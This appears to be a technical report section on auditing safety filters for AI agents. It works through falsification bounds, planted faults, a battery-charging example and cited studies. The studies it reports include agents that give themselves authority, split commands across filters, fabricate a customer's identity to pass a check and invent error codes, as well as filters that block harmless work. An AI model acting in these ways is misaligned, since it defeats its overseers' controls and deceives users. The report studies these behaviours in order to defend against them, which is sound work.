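The 2026 competition report by Khandait and colleagues includes Part-X's 95% bounds on the violating share, from ten runs on each requirement with a budget of 2,000 simulations per run. For several requirements, both bounds are zero. Read literally, this means that almost no part of the input space violates the requirement. In at least four cases, the validator confirmed counterexamples:

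| Requirement | Input format | Part-X runs with a violation | Part-X's bounds | Validated violations by other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT51: car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds | free | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | ATheNA, 5 of 10 |
| CC4: the last two of five cars keep returning to a safe gap | steps | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | ForeSee and CRLFal, 8 of 10 each |
| CCx: all four gaps between the cars stay above 7.5 | steps | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | random sampling, 6 of 10 |
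| AT52: car stays in second gear for 2.5 seconds | steps | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | random sampling, 10 of 10 |

The AT51 comparison needs care because teams could choose the shape of their inputs, so ATheNA may have searched inputs that Part-X could not produce. But Ernst's 2022 report shows that another search method in Part-X's toolbox, which used the same rule to join the input points into a curve, also found a violation of AT51 in one run of ten. The other three comparisons are cleaner because every team used the same step format.

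Part-X gives upper bounds of zero on the violating volume for CCx and AT52, even though it found violations of both in every run. A single violating point has no volume, so a counterexample alone doesn't prove these bounds wrong. Random sampling does, because it found a violation about once in 1,400 simulations for CCx and about once in 74 for AT52.

Rounding in the published table is unlikely to explain this. The table uses scientific notation and prints other bounds as small as 0.000027, so a small positive number should have appeared as one. More likely explanations lie in how Part-X works.

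Part-X checks its model at a finite number of random points in each box. If the violating part of a box is small, every point can miss it. The model can also be wrong. Part-X assumes that the robustness varies smoothly within regions of the input space, and that the initial samples give a model good enough to pass a standard statistical check. The gear rules fit the smoothness assumption poorly because they have plateaus and sudden jumps.

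The number of inputs is a further problem. The F-16 test varied three angles, while the line of cars has 20 throttle values and 20 brake values in the step format. Cutting each of these 40 ranges in half once would make about a trillion boxes. Two thousand simulations can sample only a tiny fraction of them, so the model has to estimate the results in nearly all the boxes. Pedrielli and colleagues list higher dimensions as a subject for future work.

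In the F-16 study, the bounds came from the spread of estimates across repeated runs, so they measured only random variation between runs and missed any error that every run shared. If the competition's bounds were computed the same way, ten runs that all estimated zero would produce an interval from zero to zero, even if the model fitted badly.

Khandait and colleagues say explicitly that they do not analyse these figures in depth, and nearly all of the figures date from the 2022 competition. The figures are therefore a poor basis for dismissing Part-X, which did well on the F-16. But a tester who uses a model to bound the share of violating inputs should also run a few thousand random inputs and report the 3/*n* limit beside the model's. For CCx and AT52, those random inputs would have shown that the zero was wrong.

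### Testing the search with planted faults

A search that finds nothing is more informative if the tester knows what that search usually finds. The tester can learn this by planting faults in copies of the filter and running the search on each copy with the same budget as for the real filter.

One copy of the office assistant's filter might have a payment limit of $5,000 instead of $500. Another could let one approval cover every later email, and a third could reset the daily total whenever a session starts. Deleting a whole rule imitates a specification gap. For each copy, the tester should first record a harmful trace that the fault lets through, since some changes have no effect. For example, if the payment tool refuses anything above $400, raising the filter's limit to $5,000 creates no harmful trace for the search to find.

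Let *d* be the share of planted faults that the search finds, and *q* the tester's estimate, before the search, of the probability that the real filter has such a fault. After a clean search, that probability falls to

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

With *q* = 30%, a report of "no violation found" reduces the probability of a fault to about 4% if the search finds 90% of planted faults, but only to about 26% if it finds 20% of them.

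The zero-failure bound applies here too. If the search finds all of 20 independently chosen faults, the 95% upper limit on the share it misses is 14%. This limit holds for faults drawn from the same source as the planted ones, so someone who didn't build the search should choose which faults to plant, preferably from bugs that have occurred in real filters. For example, a planted fault in Cedar's group-membership operator could have revealed earlier that the team's tests were weak there.

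A tester should measure each search method separately, and then the combination. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four falsification methods on systems with AI controllers. Each method failed to break at least one system that another method broke. A combination may therefore find most planted faults even if each method in it misses many.

### Benchmarks built to contain violations

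Planted faults test a search on one filter. Synthetic benchmarks let testers vary the whole system, including how hard its violations are to find. The program FalBenchGen generates such benchmarks for falsification tools. The system under test is a neural network, which FalBenchGen trains to reproduce a set of input and output traces that fit a chosen formula in signal temporal logic.

Khandait and colleagues added five of these systems to the competition in 2025, partly because the field has so few benchmarks. The following year, every tool with a result for the fourth system found a violation of its requirement in at least six runs out of ten, while no tool found one for the second system. The result for the second system measures the tools only if somebody has recorded an input that violates its requirement. A trained network copies its examples imperfectly, so it may not contain a violation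 that the designer intended. The designer should therefore replay each intended violation on the finished network.

Tool-call filters are closer to the programs that Howar, Mues and colleagues describe in *The RERS Challenge* (2021). Their generator also starts from chosen temporal-logic properties, but it turns them step by step into ordinary program code, with adjustable difficulty. A tester could use the same approach to generate many artificial filters and simulated offices, some with a known harmful sequence of three calls and others with one of ten calls. The results would show how long a sequence the search can find within its budget.

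### When to stop searching

Plotting the number of distinct faults found against the number of trials helps a tester judge whether a search ran enough trials. Suppose a search finds 11 of 20 planted faults in the first 1,000 trials, 16 by 10,000 and 18 by 100,000. The curve is still rising, so stopping at 10,000 would have been too early, and a search that finds no faults in the real filter after 10,000 trials deserves less trust than one that finds none after 100,000.

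Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rule for estimating the chance that the next trial reveals a new fault. If the trials are random and independent, that chance is roughly the number of faults seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. For example, if two faults have each appeared once in 10,000 trials, the chance is about one in 5,000.

A flat curve is harder to interpret with an adaptive search. It could mean that few faults remain, or that the search keeps finding the same fault, as adaptive stress testing tended to do with the self-driving truck. The tester can fix the known fault and restart the search, or try a different method. The plot should count distinct faults instead of counterexamples, because a thousand payments to account numbers ending in 7 all come from one mistake.

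### What a proof adds

No matter how good the search is, claiming that no violation exists requires an argument that covers every case. Formal verification can supply that argument for a filter's code. Zheng and colleagues recommend focusing verification on components whose correctness can be specified and checked independently, because verifying a large AI model directly raises severe problems of scale and specification.

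A proof about a filter covers every proposal, including those from an optimizing proposer, but it depends on the earlier premises about the specification, the recorded facts and the filter's coverage. The program that runs must also match the one in the proof. The Cedar team checks this by differential testing.

A search is a good test of these premises. If it runs the real filter in a realistic simulation and finds harm despite a sound proof, at least one premise is false, and the counterexample helps identify which. In turn, a proof that the code never accepts a payment above $500 lets the search focus entirely on combinations of smaller payments.

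### Checking every case

Some filters are small enough to check without a theorem prover. Suppose the payment tool takes a two-digit supplier code and a whole-dollar amount from $1 to $1,000. The filter should accept a payment only if the supplier is approved, the amount is at most $500, and the day's total stays within $2,000.

There are 100 supplier codes and 1,000 amounts, so the agent can make 100,000 different proposals. The recorded total can be any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $2,000, which gives 2,001 states. A program can therefore try every proposal in every state with about 200 million checks, which takes less than four minutes at a million checks a second.

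This covers payment sequences of any length. The day starts with a total of zero, and if every accepted payment from a permitted total leads to another permitted total, no sequence can leave the permitted range. The proposer can't produce a combination of state and proposal that the tester hasn't checked. The same run can also detect false blocks by checking whether the filter accepts every payment the rule permits.

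The method works if the filter is deterministic, each argument has a limited set of values, and the state includes everything the code reads. Typed arguments, such as two-digit supplier codes, help a lot because the tester can try every value. If the tool took supplier names as free text, a tester who tried the names of a few unknown suppliers could miss that the filter compares only the first eight letters.

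Exhaustive testing is also harder when the filter's decision depends on earlier payments. Under a sliding 24-hour limit, even four earlier payments of up to $500 each, timed to the minute, allow more than 10²² histories. A tester can't try them all, but the short argument given earlier for the sliding total covers every one.

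## How to audit a filter placed in front of an AI agent

Most filters for AI agents are too complicated to check case by case. They guard many tools, remember earlier calls and depend on facts that other programs supply. An audit of such a filter has to use proof where it can and search everywhere else, in roughly this order:

| Step | Standing for AI agents |
|---|---|
| 1. State the harm and choose a judge | Established in safety engineering, with early adaptations to agents |
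| 2. List the filter's premises | Inferred from run time assurance |
| 3. Build a simulator with no real effects | Established |
| 4. Run proposers of rising strength | Replays and random tests are established; optimising against the filter is mostly inferred from falsification |
| 5. Minimise and replay each counterexample | Established in software testing |
| 6. Repair the filter and rerun everything | Established in software testing |

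"Inferred" means that engineers use this practice for aircraft and cars, and that there is good reason, but little direct evidence, to expect it to work as well for agents. Kekatos and colleagues come close to the full sequence. They tested their medical-evacuation filter in simulation against scripted, randomly generated and language-model planners, looked for ways around it, fixed the gaps they found and reran every experiment. The main omission was an optimiser that searched for violations.

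### The example: charging a battery

Suppose an agent controls the charging of a battery. At each step it proposes a power *P* from 0 to 6, and the battery's temperature *T* changes according to

next *T* = *T* + 0.5*P* − 0.1(*T* − 25).

Charging heats the battery, and the surrounding 25 °C air cools it. The battery starts at 25 °C and must never exceed 45 °C. The filter checks only that *P* is at most 6.

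The agent must deliver 72 units of charge in 24 steps. It alternates between 6 and 0 units per step, which lets the battery cool after every burst, and the temperature peaks near 40.8 °C however long the pattern continues.

### State the harm and test the judge

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts from losses, adapting System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation and other high-risk fields. The designer lists the people the agent affects, what each of them values, and which agent behaviour could cause them to lose it. A designer who starts from a list of tools will tend to write one rule per tool.

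One example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books a sensitive medical appointment over a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Reading the calendar, moving a meeting and emailing the participants are all part of its job, so a rule for each tool would probably miss the leak. An auditor who asks how the agent could damage the user's privacy would find it.

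For the battery, the loss is overheating, and the harm specification is G (*T* ≤ 45). The judge reads the simulator's true temperature, independently of anything the filter computes. Robustness is 45 minus the highest temperature reached.

An audit needs a checker, separate from the filter, to decide whether the agent finished its task, and that checker needs testing too. *Veritas* (2026) tested the checkers of existing benchmarks on correct runs, slightly wrong runs and runs in which the agent did nothing. Only 89 of 146 airline and banking tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench had a fully reliable checker. On 33 others the checker accepted at least one slightly wrong run, and on some it did not distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing. Such a checker is useless for auditing a filter, because it would pass an agent whose every action the filter had blocked.

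### Turn the premises into switches

The battery filter protects the battery only if:

- a power of at most 6 never heats it past 45 °C;
- each command lasts one step;
- nobody else is charging the same battery;
- every command passes through the filter.

The tester should be able to make each premise fail in the simulator, since no search can find a failure that the simulator rules out.

The last premise deserves a separate test. When Kekatos and colleagues listed every tool that could place a casualty record somewhere, they found three that did so without the location check. An agent that couldn't send a record to a forbidden site could copy it there instead. They also found that the agent could grant itself the authority that a rule required. They fixed the first fault and added a test that tries a forbidden location with every record-placing tool and passes only if each attempt is refused.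 For the second, they made the filter track who issued each authority and ignore any that came from the agent.

### Build a simulator without real effects

The simulator should run the real filter code against imitation tools, such as a bank with invented money and a mail server that delivers nothing. It needs no real passwords or internet access. The tester must be able to reset the simulator to any recorded state.

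*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes a good check for simulated tasks. Before admitting a task, its developers execute two reference runs through the agent's own tools. One completes the task within the rules, and the other breaks a rule and earns more than any compliant run could. Without the first run, an auditor can't tell whether a failure to finish the task points to a false block, because the task may be impossible within the rules. The second run shows that an optimizing proposer has a reason to misbehave. The check also catches many bad tasks. An automated builder received 24 requests for such workflows, and only seven results passed all the study's checks.

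The simulator should log whatever a rule might need. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* proposes twelve fields for each event: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, its object and recipient, the source of the information, the approval, the session, the state before and after, and how far to trust the source. For the battery, the actor field matters once there is a second agent, because two commands of 3 heat it as much as one command of 6.

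### Run proposers of rising strength

The tester then runs five kinds of proposer against the filter, starting with the weakest:

| Proposer | What it does with the battery | Result when the filter checks only *P* ≤ 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replayed logs | Alternates 6 and 0 | Peaks near 40.8 °C |
| 2. Random | Draws each power evenly from 0 to 6 | Exceeds 45 °C in fewer than 1% of 24-step runs |
| 3. Error-prone | Alternates, but sometimes forgets to cool | Exceeds 45 °C if it forgets twice in a row |
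| 4. Black-box optimiser | Learns from the score of each run | Settles on constant 6 and exceeds 45 °C at step 11 |
| 5. Optimiser that knows the rules | Sees that no rule mentions temperature | Tries constant 6 first |

At constant full power, the temperature is 44.5 °C after ten steps and 45.6 °C after eleven. A search that stopped each run after ten steps would find nothing, however many runs it made.

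The order saves money and shows how much skill each failure requires. Any harm that a forgetful agent can cause will eventually happen by accident. Once the battery is warm, an agent that forgets one cooling step in 20 will forget two in a row about once in every 400. A failure that only the fifth proposer finds is less urgent, but only if the agent is cooperative.

The fourth and fifth proposers differ in their access to the filter. According to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), fuzzing usually needs little or no information about an agent's internals, so testers can reuse it across agents, whereas adversarial testing often depends on that information. The same trade-off applies to filters. A black-box optimiser works on any filter, while one that reads the rules takes more work to set up but can directly target a premise that looks weak. RoboGuard's failure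 rate roughly doubled when attackers gained full access, so a result for one level of access shouldn't be assumed to hold for the other.

*No Attack Required* (2026) is a precedent for the fourth kind for AI agents. It uses the outcomes of earlier trials to guide a search for cases where an agent's add-on skills violate their own specifications. It also intercepts each request for the user's confirmation and records what happened, instead of relying on the agent's account. Any audit with a language model as proposer should do the same.

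### Minimise, repair and rerun

An optimiser's first counterexample is usually messy, such as 24 powers with six decimal places each. The tester should delete steps and simplify numbers as long as the violation still occurs. *PBT-Bench* (2026) describes how Hypothesis, a standard testing tool, automatically shrinks every failure it finds to a minimal form.

The battery's counterexample shrinks to eleven steps at full power. If the tester can also choose the starting temperature, it shrinks to a single step, in which a command of 6 takes the battery from 44.5 °C to about 45.6 °C. This version makes it obvious that the filter ignores temperature. The tester still has to confirm that the battery can reach 44.5 °C through commands the filter accepts, which here takes ten steps at full power.

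**First repair.** The new filter forecasts the next temperature and accepts a command only if *P* ≤ 6 and

0.9*T* + 0.5*P* + 2.5 ≤ 45,

which is the earlier equation rearranged. Otherwise it sends 0. From any temperature up to 45 °C, an accepted command leads to at most 45 °C and a power of 0 leads to at most 43 °C. So if the premises hold, no proposer can overheat the battery, and all five come back with nothing.

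**Lost message** The tester now lets the connection to the battery fail occasionally, which exposes a temporal gap. When no message arrives, the battery repeats the last command it received. At 43.8 °C the filter accepts a power of 6 because it correctly forecasts 44.9 °C. At the next step the filter rejects another 6 and sends 0, but that message is lost. The battery holds 6 for a second step, and the temperature reaches 45.9 °C.

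The repair is to forecast two steps at the same power:

0.81*T* + 0.95*P* + 4.75 ≤ 45.

At 43.8 °C the highest accepted power falls from 6 to about 5. This lower limit protects against one lost message but not two in a row.

Next the tester adds a second agent with its own copy of the filter. At 44 °C, each agent requests a power of 3, and each filter forecasts 43.6 °C and accepts. The battery receives 6 and reaches 45.1 °C. The two-step forecast doesn't help, because each filter counts only its own agent's 3, which alone would let the battery cool further. Closing this compositional gap requires one filter that adds the two requests before checking them. At 44 °C, it would accept a total of about 4.85.

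Each repair left the next gap open, so a tester who reran only the latest counterexample would have stopped too early. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on a real database, where an agent may delete a stored item only if nothing else refers to it. The first filter checked only the item's own record, so it deleted items that another table still referred to. Adding a check of that table worked when the reference already existed. But when another program was adding a reference at the same time, the repaired filter still deleted the item in all 100 trials. A second repair made both programs wait for the same lock. It prevented every unsafe deletion and raised the typical deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

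A rerun should also include harmless tasks. Kekatos and colleagues' hand-written tests missed a fault that made the filter look up one authority in two inconsistent ways. Randomly generated missions exposed it when the filter refused all 33 agents that had obtained the authority properly.

Some evidence suggests that the need for repairs tapers off. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that writes new rules after each incident. Over three rounds of related tasks, its rule set grew in the second round and did not change in the third. However, those rounds drew on the same kinds of risk, and an optimiser would have searched for others.

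### False blocks

A filter that rejects everything passes every safety search. For the battery, it would send 0 forever, keep the temperature at 25 °C and never deliver any charge. So the tester has to report task completion beside violations:

| Filter | Example of a violation | Charge delivered when the tester replays the agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| *P* ≤ 6 | 45.6 °C at step 11 | 72 |
| One-step forecast | 45.9 °C after a lost message | 72 |
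| Two-step forecast of total power | 46.0 °C after two lost messages in a row | 72 |
| Total power ≤ 4 | None possible in this model | 0 |
| Reject everything | None possible in this model | 0 |

A power limit of 4 is attractive because it keeps the battery within its temperature limit even if every later message is lost. At constant power *P*, the battery's temperature approaches 25 + 5*P*, which is exactly 45 °C when *P* is 4. But the agent's ordinary commands of 6 all break the power limit.

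The best way to measure false blocks is in pairs. For each of 16 operations on computer infrastructure, Zheng, Long and colleagues prepared changes that made a pending action unsafe and others that left it safe. For example, an agent is about to publish a set of data when either the data fails a check or somebody adds an audit note. Three filters let through no unsafe writes under the conditions that the researchers had listed, so a safety test alone would have ranked them equal:

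| Filter blocks the action if | Harmless changes that caused a block | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| the record's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| the action's safety conditions no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

The third filter let through all five hazards that nobody had listed, whereas each of the stricter filters blocked three. It looks clearly better only when the tests leave out such hazards. Blocking on any change is crude, but it offers some protection against hazards missing from the specification. Which filter is better depends on how complete the list of conditions is, and the designer usually can't be sure of that.

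A filter can also obstruct safe work without blocking it. *ActPlane* (2026) counts it as an error if a guardrail discourages an agent from taking a compliant action. An agent may also abandon the rest of a task after a justified block. In *AgentGuard* (2026), 55 of 300 guarded runs of a coding agent lost harmless work that the agent could have finished.

Enforcing checks doesn't always reduce task completion. *EviACT* (2026) compared two versions of a program-repair agent on 300 tasks. One version had to pass each check before continuing, and it fixed 81.0% of the faults. The other received the same check results as advice and fixed 72.7%. Those checks tested whether a repair worked, so passing them was part of the job, which isn't the case for a rule that protects a third party.

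Testing a filter on single actions is a poor substitute for testing it on whole tasks. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested language models as guards for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The best one classified 79.9% of individual actions correctly. Over 45 full tasks, it reduced unsafe completions from 37.8% to 33.3% and left safe completions at 62.2%. It turned one unsafe completion into a safe one and stopped two other tasks, one of which the agent would have finished safely.

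### When the agent adapts to a rejection

In the battery table, the limit of 4 and the filter that rejects everything both deliver no charge. The limit of 4 does so only because the replayed log keeps sending 6 and 0 whatever the filter does. With the same limit, a live agent could switch to a steady 3, deliver all 72 units and never reach 40 °C.

Replaying a log can also miss dangers that a live agent could create. At 44 °C, the one-step filter rejects a power of 6. A replay would continue with the next logged command, but a live agent might split the 6 into two requests of 3 and send them through separate filters. Both would pass, and the battery would reach 45.1 °C.

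Many filters let the agent try again after a rejection. The one in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) passes a call, blocks it or returns advice on how to correct it, and alerts a person if the agent uses up its retries. A test of such a filter has to give the proposer the real rejection messages and let it respond to them.

Agents vary widely in how well they recover from refusals. Kekatos and colleagues ran 400 simulated missions with a scripted planner that knew none of the rules but could read the reason for a refusal. Without the filter, the planner broke a rule in 77.0% of missions. With the filter, it broke none, but it delivered the casualty's record in 85.0% of missions, down from 100%. It recovered in 80.5% of the missions in which the filter refused a proposal. In the remaining 60, no permitted facility was in reach, so not delivering the record was the correct outcome.

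*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) reports tests of safety checks on two small open language models doing customer-service tasks. The checks stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents safely completed fewer than 5% of their tasks. After a block, the better model recovered 21% of the time on simple tasks and almost never on complex ones. The agents often made up a customer's identity to get past a required check. Today's leading models would probably recover more often, but this is best measured with the agent that the filter will supervise.

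The wording of a rejection matters as well. Zheng, Long and colleagues blocked four small models in situations where no retry was safe, and counted how often they tried again:

| What the agent learned after the block | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A safety condition had failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
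| Which condition had failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

A filter's explanations help a cooperative agent, but they might also help an optimizing one, because each explanation reveals something about the rules. Kekatos and colleagues tested whether explanations made their filter easier to bypass and found no effect, but their sample was too small to be conclusive. A tester can run the optimizer with and without explanations and compare the results.

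Some agents lie when their rules leave them no honest answer. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) describes deployed agents that invented things such as error codes in this situation. An audit should therefore compare what the agent tells the user with the trace.

### What the audit's report should state

"We tested the filter and found no violations" is close to meaningless. A useful report for the battery might read as follows, with invented figures for the budget and the planted faults:

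| Item | Entry for the two-step filter on total power |
|---|---|
| Proposers | All five kinds, plus the live agent |
| Access | The fifth proposer had the filter's code and the temperature readings |
| Budget | 10,000 runs for each proposer |
| Horizon | 24 steps |
| Rule coverage | Both rules both accepted and rejected commands |
| Planted faults found | 3 of 3: a limit of 46 °C, an outdated temperature reading, an ignored second agent |
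| Counterexamples | None with single lost messages; 46.0 °C after two in a row |
| False blocks | None on the agent's log; rejects full power between 42.7 and 43.9 °C, which would be safe if every message arrived |

The audit report should also count how often the agent attempted harm, including the attempts the filter blocked. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that evaluations usually record whether a guardrail stopped the harm and seldom how often the agent tried to cause it. If only completed harms are counted, an agent that made 500 blocked attempts gets the same score as one that made none, although the first is much more likely to find a gap eventually.

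*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), which tests controls on agents that develop financial strategies, counts three things separately: how often an agent had an opportunity to cross a boundary, how often it tried to, and how often evidence confirmed that it had succeeded. In one test, agents received a file that mixed current decisions with rejected and outdated ones. Without the control, they used an invalid decision in 11 of 30 cases. When the control passed on only the current version, that number fell to zero. The zero is informative because agents did make this mistake without the control.

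### Fidelity, cost and unrealistic adversaries

The most serious objection to testing in a simulator is that it may differ from the real system. If the battery's actual cooling rate were 0.08 instead of 0.1, perhaps because of a dusty fan, the one-step filter would accept full power at 43.8 °C and predict a rise to 44.9 °C, but the battery would reach 45.3 °C. No search would find this error if the simulator used the same wrong cooling rate as the filter. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (2026), which tested an agent's recovery from crashes in a calibrated simulator, acknowledges that remote planners and physical workloads need their own evaluation.

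A partial remedy is to treat doubtful numbers, such as the cooling rate, as events that the search can vary within a plausible range. Another is to replace simulated parts with real ones. By replaying proposals on a real database, Zheng, Long and colleagues found a fault that their simulator had not revealed. One of their filters compared a record's current version with the version number in the agent's proposal, and it let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. Some models had written a different version number from the one they had read, and sometimes it happened to match the new version. Having the system store the number that the model read removed the fault.

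Tool-call filters are easier to test realistically than filters for cars because an office assistant works mostly with software. A tester can run a private copy of the real database or mail server, but can't copy the customers.

The audit is less demanding than it looks, because the first four proposers don't need a language model. Kekatos and colleagues' filter took about five millionths of a second to judge each event. At that speed, a million runs of 24 calls would take about two minutes of filtering, plus whatever time the simulated tools need. Live agents are slower. The same team ran only 12 missions per condition with a language model, which leaves wide intervals, since no violations in 12 missions is compatible with a true rate of up to 24%. Most of the work is in stating the harms and building the simulator, and it may not be worth doing for an agent whose actions are all easy to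 undo.

The last objection is that no real agent behaves like an optimiser, and a critic could support it with figures from Zheng, Long and colleagues. One of their safeguards checked a record and then wrote to it in a separate operation. When the researchers forced a change between the check and the write, 45.5% of all writes were unsafe. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% were. The critic would say that the second figure is the realistic one.

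That is right only if neither the agent nor an outsider can influence the timing. The report should give both figures and name the weakest proposer that found the failure, so that readers can decide which figure applies. Even at 0.2%, one write in 500 is unsafe, and a busy system could make 500 writes within minutes.

### Published agendas for run-time assurance

Three research agendas propose how to assure AI systems at run time, and they disagree about what kind of guarantee to aim for.

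Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, writing about vehicles and robots, give testing the largest role. They want testers to focus on behaviour near the limits of each component's contract and to use the counterexamples to correct the specifications. They would also use tests to set the thresholds at which a Simplex switch hands over to the backup. They insist that such a threshold is evidence, not a guarantee, and that nobody should merge proofs, test results and field records into one confidence score. They would leave verifying whole general-purpose models until last.

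Bensalem and colleagues want each of their three layers to have a measured probability of success, but they acknowledge several obstacles. An agent's steps depend on one another, so the usual statistics don't apply. Conditions drift after deployment, and a new version of the model requires new measurements. The framework doesn't yet cover systems with multiple agents. An optimizing proposer would shift the probabilities too. Bensalem and colleagues also concede that a very cautious layer could be certified while blocking every action, and they leave that problem open.

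Doshi and colleagues prefer rules without probabilities. They would classify every data flow and sequence of calls as forbidden, required, freely allowed or referred to the user. Tools would have to label their data as private or public so that code can apply the rules. In a small formal model of the calendar agent, a program searched every trace up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks when there were no rules, but none once the rules were added. It also confirmed that, under the rules, the agent could still move a meeting and notify people. This last check is the simplest test for false blocks, and the other two agendas would benefit from it, but so far it covers only one small model with three tools.

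When a filter faces an optimizing proposer, Doshi and colleagues' approach suits auditing the filter's rules, and Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues' approach suits auditing the premises behind those rules. Bensalem and colleagues' probabilities are most useful for events that nobody chooses, such as the battery's lost messages.

All three approaches still need much work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that run-time monitoring is the most mature and the only one with demonstrated use in production. But its guarantees cover only the next step or next few steps, which is why the battery's first repair failed.
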